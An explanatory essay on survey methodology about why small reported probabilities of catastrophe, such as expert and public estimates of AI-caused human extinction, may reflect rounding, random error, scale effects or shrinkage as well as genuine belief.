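# Separating genuine belief from response noise in small survey probabilities of catastrophe

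## Small probabilities of catastrophe in surveys, and how an answer can mislead

Researchers regularly survey experts and the public about the chance that a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or a loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI), will kill much or all of humanity. Respondents usually give a probability, and the typical answer is often a few percent. The best-known example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among published AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the median answer to one question in the 2023 round was a 5% chance that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a newer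 survey of such risks, from May and June 2026.

A respondent can arrive at "5%" in very different ways, one of which is careful estimation. For example, a researcher might see a 50% chance that AI systems come to outperform people at every task this century and a 10% chance that people then permanently lose control of them, and multiply the two to get 5%. Some ESPAI participants have surely reasoned this way, but probably not most, since only about 10% reported having thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

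Another respondent feels only that the risk is small but not zero, and 5% is a convenient way to express that. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, found that percent-chance answers in a large American survey cluster at multiples of 5 and 10. The US intelligence guidelines that Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested in *Verbal probabilities* define "very unlikely" as 5–20%, so an answer of 5% may be little more than those words turned into a number. The translation can be loose, as in an anecdote that Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, tells in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In his retelling, a New York Times podcaster asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause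 human extinction, and Khan said she was optimistic but that the chance was "not zero", "maybe like 15%".

Some respondents drag the slider to an arbitrary point and move on. This seldom produces exactly 5%, and because 95 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 are above 5, random answers are mostly large and only occasionally look like a careful small probability. Experts also misread questions. On an ESPAI item about how much slower AI would have progressed with half the funding or computing gains, Grace and colleagues saw many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and they suspected that respondents had misunderstood the question.

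Finally, the 5% may be somebody else's number. Public figures have offered many estimates, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists 10–20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Even specialists borrow from others. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, Karger watched an expert defend a forecast by citing a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster, a person with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, objected that an opinion one defers to is not evidence. Language models may do something similar on a larger scale. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the ESPAI question to 241 of them and got answers tightly bunched around 10%. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts,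 forecasters or the like, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published polls and other training data.

In the survey's data file these answers look identical. That became a matter of public interest in September 2026, when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios compared this to Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) wrote that P(doom), the insiders' shorthand for such figures, was "suddenly mainstream", but doubted that swapping them is a good way to start a serious conversation.

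The size of the probability matters a great deal for policy. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 400 million lives, and a 1 in a million chance to 8,000. The first figure could justify very costly restrictions on AI development. The second, taken alone, would be hard to tell apart from hazards that governments already tolerate. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. An error of a few percentage points in either number could reverse such a comparison.

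### The parts of an answer

A simple model helps to keep the possibilities apart:

answer = belief + random error + systematic error

Suppose a respondent believes the risk is 2%. A slip of the slider adds 1 point to the answer, and an example of "10%" earlier in the questionnaire adds another 2 points, as it does for most respondents. The analyst sees only the recorded answer of 5%.

Random error varies from one respondent or occasion to the next, like the slip of the slider. Systematic error pushes most respondents' answers in the same direction, as in the earlier example. Together they make up response noise, which is everything in an answer that comes from how the question was asked or answered rather than from what the respondent believes. Psychologists have long used models of this kind. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), for instance, explains several well-known biases in judgment as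 probability theory plus random noise.

The two errors need different remedies. Surveying more people reduces random error in the average if upward and downward slips balance, but near zero they don't. Someone who believes the probability is 0.1% can overshoot by 50 percentage points but undershoot by only 0.1. A larger sample also doesn't correct the error from a misleading example that every respondent saw.

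The model also simplifies by treating each respondent's belief as a single number. Many people have only a vague sense of the risk, which a range describes more accurately. Giustinelli and colleagues therefore replace each answer with an interval that is likely to contain the true belief. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) points out that if a person rounds to the nearest 5%, an answer of 5% shows only that the belief is between 2.5% and 7.5%.

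### Percentage points and orders of magnitude

The size of an error depends on the scale used to measure it. The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p / (1 − p). A probability of 5% gives odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19. *Log odds* are the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by ten, or one order of magnitude.

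| Probability | As "1 in X" | Odds | Log odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 to 19 | −1.28 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | −3.00 |
| 0.0000067% | 1 in 15 million | 1 to 14,999,999 | −7.18 |

The last row comes from a real survey. It is the median probability of human extinction by 2100 that members of the public gave after Karger's team showed them the odds of some rare events.

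On the percentage scale, nearly all the distance in this table lies between 50% and 5%. The step from 0.1% to 1 in 15 million is less than a tenth of a percentage point, too small for an ordinary slider to register, but in log odds it is the largest step in the table, at more than four orders of magnitude. An error of one percentage point barely changes the answer of someone whose belief is 50%, but it turns a belief of 1 in 15 million into an answer of about 1%, some 150,000 times too high.

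The choice of scale depends partly on what one wants to know, and it can change a finding. During the XPT, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the groups roughly halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6. As a ratio it shrank much less, from 12 to about 8, and Karger doubted that anyone who cares about ratios would call this convergence.

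### The typical answer and the average answer

Survey reports reduce hundreds of answers to one number, usually the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. For small probabilities, the two can differ widely. Kauk reports that the 1,321 answers to the ESPAI question on extinction or disempowerment ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Five answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would have the same median and mean. Four of these answers are below the mean because the 65% answer makes up most of the sum.

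The mean is sensitive to a few very high answers, whether these come from deeply worried researchers or from stray clicks. The median is not, but because people favor round numbers, it tends to stay on one round number and then jump to the next. Grace and colleagues asked other participants a variant of the question about human inability to control AI. The share who answered at least 10% was 47% on the original wording and 51% on the variant. That four-point difference was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%.

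### A small share of people and a small probability

"Three percent" in a headline about AI risk can mean that 3% of respondents gave a particular answer, or that a typical respondent put the probability at 3%. These are easy to confuse and can even suggest opposite conclusions. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and found that only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. This does not contradict a median probability of 5%, because a researcher can put 10% on extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

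Survey results in which a large share of people report a risk need the same careful interpretation. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents in a US poll warned of a moderate risk. We don't know what probability they had in mind. The literature that the European food safety regulator reviewed for its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* shows that people attach very different numbers to the same probability word.

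Noise also affects the two kinds of figure differently. Suppose that in a survey of 1,000 people, 60 click at random and 940 answer carefully. If all the careful respondents answer no to a yes-or-no question ("Do you expect AI to wipe out humanity?"), about 30 of the random clickers will still say yes, producing a 3% share that is entirely noise.

Suppose the same people instead state a probability from 0% to 100%, and all the careful ones believe 0.1%. The median stays at 0.1% whatever the other 60 answer, but the mean rises to about 3% if their answers average 50%. Careless answers can therefore distort a mean probability as easily as a small share, and much more easily than a median. Random clicking alone could lift the median from below 5% to 5% only if more than half of all respondents clicked at random, which is hard to believe of the researchers who answered the ESPAI.

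If most respondents write 5% because it is the smallest number that feels natural to them, the median is 5%, and neither more care nor a larger sample will reveal this systematic error. Rounding doesn't affect the share of people who answer yes to a yes-or-no question, but the habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire proposes can inflate it. Random clicks could hardly have produced the 3% in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, because respondents had to type their worry in their own words. The weak point of that figure is how the researchers sorted the answers into categories. They counted "alignment and control", at 4%, separately from existential risk.

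### Who answers, and who is right

Even a survey without response noise can mislead through selection, when the people who answer differ from those who do not. Kestin and Soares (2026) give an extreme case in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They polled people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Before the event, the audience's mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was 50.5%, and afterwards the median was 70%. These answers may all be sincere, but they are a poor guide to what other people think.

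Expert surveys have milder versions of the problem. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, as did 7.6% of those contacted for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. AI Impacts paid participants and limited advance hints about the subject, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but people who responded could still differ in opinion from those who didn't. In the XPT, selection may have worked in both directions. Three superforecasters told Karger they were staying away because they did not find the risks credible. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours on forecasts.

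A sincere answer of 5% can still be wrong by orders of magnitude, and a random click can land near the truth. Grace and colleagues note that AI researchers are not trained forecasters and that their answers shift with the wording of a question, but also that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate in other fields. Harford quotes Hinton as saying that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". We can check most forecasts by setting a deadline and waiting, but, as Harford observes, that is not much use when the event is the death of everyone. Waiting also helps little with disasters that some people would survive, if they are rare enough. The problem Karger discussed with one-in-a-billion events is that almost none of them will happen, so a forecaster who said 1% and one who said one in a million will end up with nearly the same record.

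## What would make a reported probability a genuine belief

Even when nobody can check whether a reported probability of 5% is right, we can ask whether the respondent believes it. Researchers can't observe beliefs directly, so they infer them from what else the person says and does. They have five main tests, each of which can pass someone who has no belief and fail someone who has one.

### Five tests

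The simplest criterion is *stability*, meaning that a person who is asked the same question again gives about the same answer. Habit can produce stable answers without any belief. Giustinelli and colleagues found that respondents each rounded in much the same way between 2002 and 2014, so someone who writes 5% whenever a topic is unfamiliar may well do it again two years later. On the other hand, an AI researcher who follows the news could move from 3% to 10% within months and believe each number at the time.

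*Invariance to format* means that a person gives the same probability as a percentage, as odds or as "1 in X". Anyone who can do the arithmetic may pass this test without holding a genuine belief, by converting an arbitrary 5% into 1 in 20. A person who firmly believes that a risk is 1 in 15 million will fail it if one of the formats is a slider in whole percentages, because the slider offers nothing between 0% and 1%.

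*Coherence* is agreement with the rules of probability and with the person's other answers. The chance of surviving ten years cannot be higher than the chance of surviving five. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* reports that about a quarter of respondents in a survey of older people in India broke this kind of rule. Some of them probably had a fair idea of their health but had trouble expressing it as a probability, while anyone who answered 50% every time would have satisfied the rule.

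A person's choices can help show whether they believe the probability they reported. In the classic test, someone who believes that an event has a 5% chance will pay up to 5 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. Insurance is an everyday example of such a bet, and economists have found that Americans who think they are likely to enter a nursing home are also more likely to buy insurance for it. But choices can match an answer for other reasons. Nguyen, Villaveces and colleagues (2012), in *Adolescent Expectations of Early Death Predict Adult Risk Behaviors*, studied whether teenagers who doubted that they would live to 35 were more prone to substance use and suicide attempts as young adults. Despair could cause both the doubt and the behavior, even if the teenagers had never estimated their chance of dying. And someone who sincerely believes that extinction has a 5% chance may not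 live any differently, because one person can do so little about it.

Finally, good evidence should change a genuine belief, and irrelevant details should not. A compliant respondent passes this test by drifting toward whatever argument came last, while people with firm beliefs can seem to fail it. In a project that Karger describes in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, 22 people debated the risk from AI by 2100. One group started at 25% and the other at 0.1%, and after 50 to 100 hours they had hardly converged. Yet the skeptics expected to raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body concluded that AI models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. They put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at only about 1%. Asking people in advance what would change their minds, and by how much, is therefore more informative than watching whether a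 particular argument does.

No single test can show that a reported probability is a genuine belief, but a respondent without one who passes one test will usually fail another. For example, a respondent who always answers 50% is stable and coherent but could not name any evidence that would change the number.

### Measured, imprecise or constructed

Researchers also disagree about whether there is a definite belief to find. On the *measured* view, each person has a definite probability in mind and the survey records it with error, as in the model above. The best argument for this view is that careful follow-up questions often produce a more exact number. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) analyzed a survey that asked 1,255 older Americans without dementia about their chance of developing it. The interviewer then asked whether the answer was exact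 or rounded, and invited those who had rounded to give either a more exact number or a range. About 35% said their first answer was exact, and another 14% replaced it with an unrounded number. On average, the answers were also reasonably close to medical estimates of lifetime risk.

People's first answers tended to overstate very small probabilities and understate large ones, compared with their second answers. Giustinelli and colleagues treat the second answer as the true belief, which is a strong assumption. If second answers are noisy too, some of this pattern would appear anyway, because people whose second answer happens to be unusually low will on average have given a higher first answer.

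On the *imprecise* view, many people have no definite number, only a vague range. In the dementia study, 46.5% of respondents gave a range. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and at least a tenth were 80 points or wider. *Capturing Richer Information* (2020) argues that forcing such people to pick one number adds noise, because something irrelevant may decide their choice. The vagueness seems to reflect missing knowledge and not just a reluctance to commit. According to the published version of the dementia study, *Precise or imprecise probabilities?* (2022), rounding and ranges became much less common when people answered questions about long-term care supposing they knew whether they would develop dementia. The widths of the ranges deserve less trust, because the interviewer's examples included "between 30 and 40 percent" and "less than 20 percent", and about 60% of those who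 gave a range after the follow-up chose one exactly 10 or 20 points wide.

A rough ranking is an even weaker kind of belief. A person may be sure that nuclear war is more likely than an asteroid to kill most of humanity, but have no idea whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%.

On the *constructed* view, people have no answer until somebody asks. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, many of whom switched sides on political issues between interviews. On one issue, the data fit a model in which some people had a fixed opinion and everyone else answered as if by tossing a coin. Political scientists call such answers *non-attitudes*. Random answers often match by chance, so under this model some of the respondents who seemed steady had no opinion either. Defenders of the measured view reply that a vague question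 can also make people with steady opinions switch sides.

The political scientist John Zaller later proposed a less bleak account, in which people take in political messages, accept some of them, and answer a survey from whichever ideas come to mind. Zaller still thinks the core of this model is sound, but has conceded that it neglected opinions that political elites cannot easily shape and that people may struggle to express in a survey. Psychologists, including Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff, have similarly argued that when people are asked an unfamiliar question about their preferences or about risk, they build an answer from whatever is available, including the question's own examples and scale. Questions about extinction are about as unfamiliar as any, and few people have had reason to settle on a number before the interview. Karger concedes that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts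 in low-probability domains".

### One person, two answers

Suppose a woman tells an interviewer that the chance of human extinction by 2100 is 5%. An hour later the interviewer asks for odds, and she answers 1 in 15 million. Her answers differ by a factor of 750,000. The example is extreme, but the public's median answers differed by this much when Karger's team changed how they asked the question.

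If she has a definite belief, at least one answer is badly wrong. Averaging them doesn't help, because the result depends on the scale. It is 2.5% if we average the probabilities and about 1 in 17,000 if we average the log odds. It would be better to show her both answers, explain that they conflict, and ask which is closer to what she thinks. If she does have a definite belief, she should be able to choose fairly easily and stay near that choice when asked a month later in a third format.

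If her belief is only vague, both numbers could come from one very wide range. The interviewer can test this by asking, in each format, for the lowest and highest probability she would consider reasonable. Similar ranges would support the idea that her belief is vague. If she says 2–10% in percentages but 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million in odds, vagueness alone does not explain her answers. She may still have a belief about how likely extinction is relative to other disasters, in which case she will rank it consistently even when her numbers change.

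If the respondent made up both answers on the spot, the percentage question may have led her to choose a number that seemed "small but not zero", and the odds question one comparable to the odds of winning a lottery. Her answer should then change if the examples in the question change. The interviewer could repeat the odds question with examples such as 1 in 10 and 1 in 50. If her answer jumped to 1 in 100, that would be hard to reconcile with a definite belief.

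These follow-ups can also create the belief they are meant to detect. After an hour of thought, the respondent may settle on 0.1% and defend it sensibly. A policymaker might reasonably prefer that number to either of her first reactions, but it doesn't show that she had 0.1% in mind when the survey began.

### When "50%" means "I have no idea"

Many people say "fifty-fifty" when they don't know, and some of them write this down as 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) noticed that surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, drew suspiciously many answers of 50%. In their two studies, the excess disappeared when respondents chose from a scale with explicit options instead of giving their own number.

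*Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* reports that children, less educated adults and people who are less comfortable with numbers said "50" more often, as did people asked about events over which they felt little control. People gave fewer 50s when asked what percentage of a population would suffer some harm than when asked how likely it was to happen to one person. Questions about extinction are likely to draw many 50s, because most respondents have little control over it and the question can't be reworded as a percentage when there is only one humanity.

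In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 respondents to judge the chance of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether each number was a good estimate or whether they didn't know. Respondents explained 50% as "don't know" more often than other numbers. The "don't know" answers correlated less strongly with age, diseases and visits to specialists, which suggests they contained less information about the respondents' actual health.

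But people who have no idea don't always say 50%. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, used a survey that asked Americans for the lowest and highest values a $1,000 investment might have in a year. Someone who answers $600 and $1,100 should be nearly certain that it will be worth more than $500. If the same person puts only a 50% chance on this, that number can't mean much. Comparing answers this way, Gouret found that at least 65% of the 50s conveyed no information. But these 50s made up at most 70% of all uninformative answers, and most of the others were multiples of 5 or 10. Some surveys ask people who answer 50% whether they mean "equally likely" or are simply unsure. Gouret's result is a reason to ask people who answer 5% the same question.

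The dementia study, by contrast, is evidence against reading 50% as "no idea". People who first answered 50% were hardly more likely than the whole sample to give a range afterwards (47.6% against 46.5%), and their ranges were no wider than those of people who had started with other numbers. The topic may explain the difference, since an older person can reasonably think dementia is about as likely as not. The "no idea" reading is more convincing where the true chance is obviously far from 50%. For such cases, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, proposed redistributing the excess 50s. This can improve the estimate of a group's beliefs, but it can't recover what any one person believed.

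### Teenagers who expect to die

Adolescents' answers about their own death are useful here because the true risk is known. *Teen Expectations for Significant Life Events* (Fischhoff, Parker and colleagues, 2000) analyzed a national survey in which 3,544 young Americans answered 17 questions about their future. Most answers were realistic, but the 15- and 16-year-olds put their chance of dying within a year at 18.6% on average. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 Americans of that age die in a year.

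Answers of 50% explain only part of the overestimate. The psychology blog Mind Hacks, in *Teenagers* (2010), described a later study in which the most common answers were 5% and 10%, with an unexpectedly large group at 50%. If everyone who didn't say 50% averaged 7.5%, about a quarter of the sample would have to say 50% to bring the mean to 18.6%. Deleting those answers would still leave a mean at least 75 times too high. Skeptics suspect that people in extinction surveys may similarly say a few percent for something far less likely.

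The answers also barely changed with the length of time in question. The mean reported chance of dying by age 20 was 20.3%, hardly more than the 18.6% for a single year, although an 18.6% chance every year would come to about 56% over four years. The answers seem to reflect a general sense of threat. In the study that Mind Hacks described, they were strongly related to how much crime the teenagers expected to experience, but only weakly, if at all, to past violence or health problems.

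The teenagers' answers on other topics had some predictive value. Persoskie (2013), in *How well can adolescents really judge risk?*, compared answers from the same survey with what happened a year later. When a girl who became pregnant was paired at random with one who didn't, the girl who became pregnant had given the higher chance about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple score based on sexual history and peers' behavior did much better, at 87%, and adding the girls' own estimates didn't improve it. More than half of those who became pregnant had put the chance at 0%, and many of them probably believed it.

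### Bets that nobody could collect

Economists like bets because they make insincere answers costly. But a ticket that pays out on human extinction is worthless because nobody would be left to collect, so a person certain of extinction has no more reason to buy it than a person who thinks extinction is impossible.

A bet on human extinction can work if the skeptic pays first. The skeptic gives a worried person $100 today, and the worried person repays an agreed sum in ten years if humanity still exists. If money otherwise earns 5% a year, someone who sees no risk should promise to repay at most $163. Someone who believes there is a 5% chance of extinction within the decade should accept up to $171, because they have a 5% chance of never having to repay. In principle, the highest repayment a person accepts therefore reveals their belief. In practice, a 5% belief raises the acceptable interest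 rate by only about half a percentage point a year, and an urgent need for cash or doubts about repayment could easily have a larger effect. A 0.1% belief raises the highest acceptable repayment by only 16 cents.

Another option is to bet on earlier events that bear on the risk, such as a war between major powers by 2030. But events that are informative enough about the risk are hard to find. In Karger's project with the 22 participants, resolving the best short-term question was expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap between the groups.

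People could in theory settle a bet on a catastrophe that leaves survivors, but that is a different event from extinction. The experts in the XPT gave a 20% chance that at least 10% of humanity would die within a five-year period by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. Dividing these figures suggests that the experts expected roughly 30% of such catastrophes to end in extinction and the superforecasters roughly 11%, and no bet could settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

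An interviewer can also ask, without offering payment, whether extinction is more or less likely than drawing the only red ball from an urn of 20 balls, then 1,000, then a million. Insincere answers carry no penalty, but nobody has to survive to collect a payment, and respondents only have to compare two chances instead of producing a number. The first urn could influence later answers, so different respondents should start with urns of different sizes.

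## How random error raises small probabilities

Random errors don't cancel near 0%, because answers can be too high by much more than they can be too low. Suppose two people both believe that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and both slip while setting a slider. One slips 3 percentage points to the right and answers 3.1%. The other slips 3 points to the left, which would give −2.9%, but the slider stops at 0%. The average of the two answers is 1.55%, more than fifteen times what either person believes.

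Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, call this a scale-end effect. At the ends of the scale, they write, "the errors have only one way to go". They studied how confident people are in their answers to two-option questions, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more inhabitants, on a scale from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. People had seemed overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and psychologists had proposed various mental biases to explain this. Juslin and colleagues found that the pattern nearly vanished once they corrected for the scale-end effect and one other statistical artifact. The same effect makes errors lopsided near 0% on a scale that starts there.

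### How far the average can rise

A few random clickers can lift the mean far above what everyone else believes without moving the median. If 95% of respondents report a belief of 0.1% and the other 5% click at random, the mean is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 2.6%

The random answers supply 96% of this.

The mean can also rise when every respondent thinks about the question. Suppose their answers scatter around a median of 0.1%, with about two-thirds between 0.01% and 1%. Errors that balance on a log scale don't balance in percentage points, because a tenfold overestimate adds 0.9 points and a tenfold underestimate subtracts only 0.09. If the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s* orders of magnitude, the mean is larger than the median by a factor of exp[(*s* ln 10)² / 2]. When *s* = 1, as in this example, the factor is about 14 and the mean is 1.4%.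 The formula includes a few impossible answers above 100%, and counting these as 100% lowers the mean to 1.2%.

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Middle two-thirds of answers | Mean by the formula | Mean with answers capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% to 0.3% | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| 1 | 0.01% to 1% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.003% to 3% | 39% | 5.1% |

With a standard deviation of 1, about 2.3% of respondents answer above 10%, but their answers make up more than half of the capped mean.

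The median is 0.1% in every row, which limits how much random error can explain. If we combine the two cases, with a spread of one order of magnitude and 5% of respondents clicking at random, the median rises only from 0.1% to about 0.12%. About 41% of respondents would have to answer at random to raise it to 1%. A median of 5%, like the one in the ESPAI, therefore requires something that raises most people's answers.

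### Noise in everyone's memory

Random error can have such a widespread effect if it enters before people settle on an answer. In *Surprisingly Rational*, the computer scientist Fintan Costello and the mathematical physicist Paul Watts suppose that people judge how likely an event is by searching their memories for examples of it. They also assume that people have a small chance, *d*, of misreading each memory, and so counting an example as a non-example or the reverse.

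Take someone who remembers 1,000 days, one of them with snow, and who misreads 5% of memories. This person mistakes about 50 of the 999 snowless days for snowy ones and has a 95% chance of recognizing the day when it did snow. The count comes to about 51, and the answer is 5.1% instead of 0.1%. In general, for a true proportion *p*,

expected answer = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*d* = (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*

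With *d* = 5%, the formula turns 0.1% into 5.09% and 99.9% into 94.91%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Each misreading is random, but when the true proportion is tiny, non-examples far outnumber examples, so most misreadings count a non-example as an example. People with the same noise tend to overestimate by the same amount, so the median rises along with the mean.

Costello and Watts tested the model by asking people about the weather on a randomly chosen day in Ireland. The chances of "cold" and "windy" should add up to the same total as the chances of "cold and windy" and "cold or windy". The model adds equal noise to both totals, so on average they should match even if all four estimates are biased. Among 83 participants who judged 12 pairs of weather events, the average difference was only 0.66 points on a 100-point scale. Among another 66 participants, it was further from zero, at −3.9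 points. A similar comparison in that group gave +3.8, and Costello and Watts pooled the two to get −0.01.

Their better evidence comes from comparisons in which the noise should not cancel. The chance of "cold" plus the chance of "windy and not cold" should equal the chance of "cold or windy". But the sum contains two noisy estimates and is compared with only one, so the model predicts that it will be too high by *d*. In four such comparisons, the excess was between 22.5 and 26.5 points. In two others, where the model predicts an excess of 2*d*, it was 48.7 and 52.7. It is hard to see why an unrelated set of mental shortcuts would produce almost exactly double the excess.

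These results put *d* at about 25%, five times the value in the snow example. With that much noise, people who believe that extinction has a 0.1% chance should answer about 25% on average. The ESPAI median is far lower, so at least the weather value of *d* can't apply to extinction. People also can't judge extinction from memories of past cases, as they can with weather, and the experiments didn't test events as rare as one in a thousand.

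A catastrophe survey could test the model. If people judge several mutually exclusive causes of extinction separately, random error should raise each estimate by about *d*. For five causes with a 0.1% chance each and *d* = 5%, the model predicts that the separate estimates will add up to about 25.5%, while a single estimate of the chance that any of the five causes extinction will be about 5.5%.

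### Overconfident and underconfident at once

Random error can also mislead researchers who compare answers with what actually happened. For years, psychologists who sorted judgments by the true probability found that people stay too close to the middle of the scale, while those who sorted them by the stated probability found the opposite bias, that people are too sure of themselves. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalyzed three studies and got both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis. They then reproduced both results with a model in which each answer is a true judgment plus random error.

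Random error in reporting can raise small probabilities. In an invented example, the chance of rain is 10% on half of the days and 90% on the other half. A forecaster always knows which it is but writes down the wrong number one time in ten. The average forecast is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18% on the days with a 10% chance and 82% on the days with a 90% chance, so the forecaster seems too reluctant to give extreme probabilities.

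In the same set of forecasts, the forecaster wrote 90% for 500 days. The chance of rain was 90% on 450 of those days and 10% on the other 50. Rain should fall on about 410 of the 500 days, or 82%, so the forecaster looks overconfident even though their beliefs were exactly right.

So people who give high answers about rare events may not hold exaggerated beliefs. How likely a high answer is to be noise depends on what other respondents believe. If 95% of respondents believe 0.1% and 5% click at random, every answer above 10% is noise. If instead 85% believe 0.1%, 10% believe 20% and 5% click at random, only about three in ten of the answers above 10% are noise. Asking the question again would help distinguish these cases, because random clickers rarely repeat their answers.

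### Doubtful people answer closer to 50%

People often know that their judgments are unreliable. The economists Enke and Graeber measured this awareness in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023). In their main experiment on beliefs, a computer chose one of two bags of red and blue balls and drew balls from it. The 500 online participants were told how likely the computer had been to choose each bag and which balls it had drawn, and they estimated the chance that it had chosen bag A. They also said how certain they were that the best possible estimate was within 1 percentage point of theirs. *Cognitive uncertainty* is 100% minus this certainty, and it was above zero for 93% of the estimates.

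When the correct probability rose by 10 percentage points, answers rose by about 7 points on average among participants with no cognitive uncertainty, but by only about 5 among those with a cognitive uncertainty of 50%. Enke and Graeber calculated that the answers moved toward a default of 52%. Doubtful participants therefore overestimated unlikely events and underestimated likely ones, while the median answers of the more confident half were fairly close to correct. The same pattern appeared when Enke and Graeber compared 1,000 participants' forecasts of American stock prices with historical frequencies.

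A third factor, such as inattention, could explain this correlation, although comprehension questions and attention checks had already removed 54% of the people who tried to join the experiment on beliefs. Enke and Graeber also made the problem harder for some participants by replacing plain percentages with arithmetic expressions. The correct answers stayed the same, but cognitive uncertainty rose by 48% and participants' answers moved further toward the middle. This is good evidence that difficulty itself causes this shift.

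It is much less clear how strong the pull would be at 0.1%. Enke and Graeber also fitted a line to their data in log odds. If we extend it to a correct probability of 0.1%, the typical answer is 2.7% for someone with no doubts and 8.7% for someone with a cognitive uncertainty of 50%. These are very similar to the answers people give about extinction, but I would not rely on them, because the bag problems supplied all the necessary information and the analysis counted answers of 0% as 1%, which by itself keeps the line from falling very low.

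### Error, or a sensible allowance for ignorance?

So far this pull toward the middle has counted as noise, but it may be good judgment. Enke and Graeber describe the average answer with a simple formula:

answer = λ × own estimate + (1 − λ) × default

Here λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight that people give to their own estimate, and the default is what they would have said without thinking about the problem. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining evidence with prior beliefs, people whose estimates are unreliable should shrink them somewhat toward the default.

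Suppose a woman works out that the risk of extinction is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that her reasoning is worthless, in which case she would have no idea and say 50%. Her overall probability is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%. That is her belief, and an analyst who "corrected" it to 0.1% would replace it with a number she doesn't fully trust.

Whether her answer is also sensible depends on the default. In the bag experiment, 50% is a natural default because there are two bags and no reason to favor either. But not knowing whether humanity will go extinct doesn't make extinction as likely as survival. If she fell back on 1% instead of 50%, the same 10% doubt would give her only 0.19%. The scale matters too, since moving a tenth of the way from 0.1% to 50% in log odds gives her only 0.2%.

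We can't tell from a survey's mean whether shrinkage or noise raised it. If everyone starts from 0.1%, the mean is 5.09% whether 10% of respondents click at random, everyone misreads 5% of memories, or everyone shrinks a tenth of the way toward 50%. Enke and Graeber accept that their own results could come either from people who always blend their estimate with a default or from people who sometimes answer at random.

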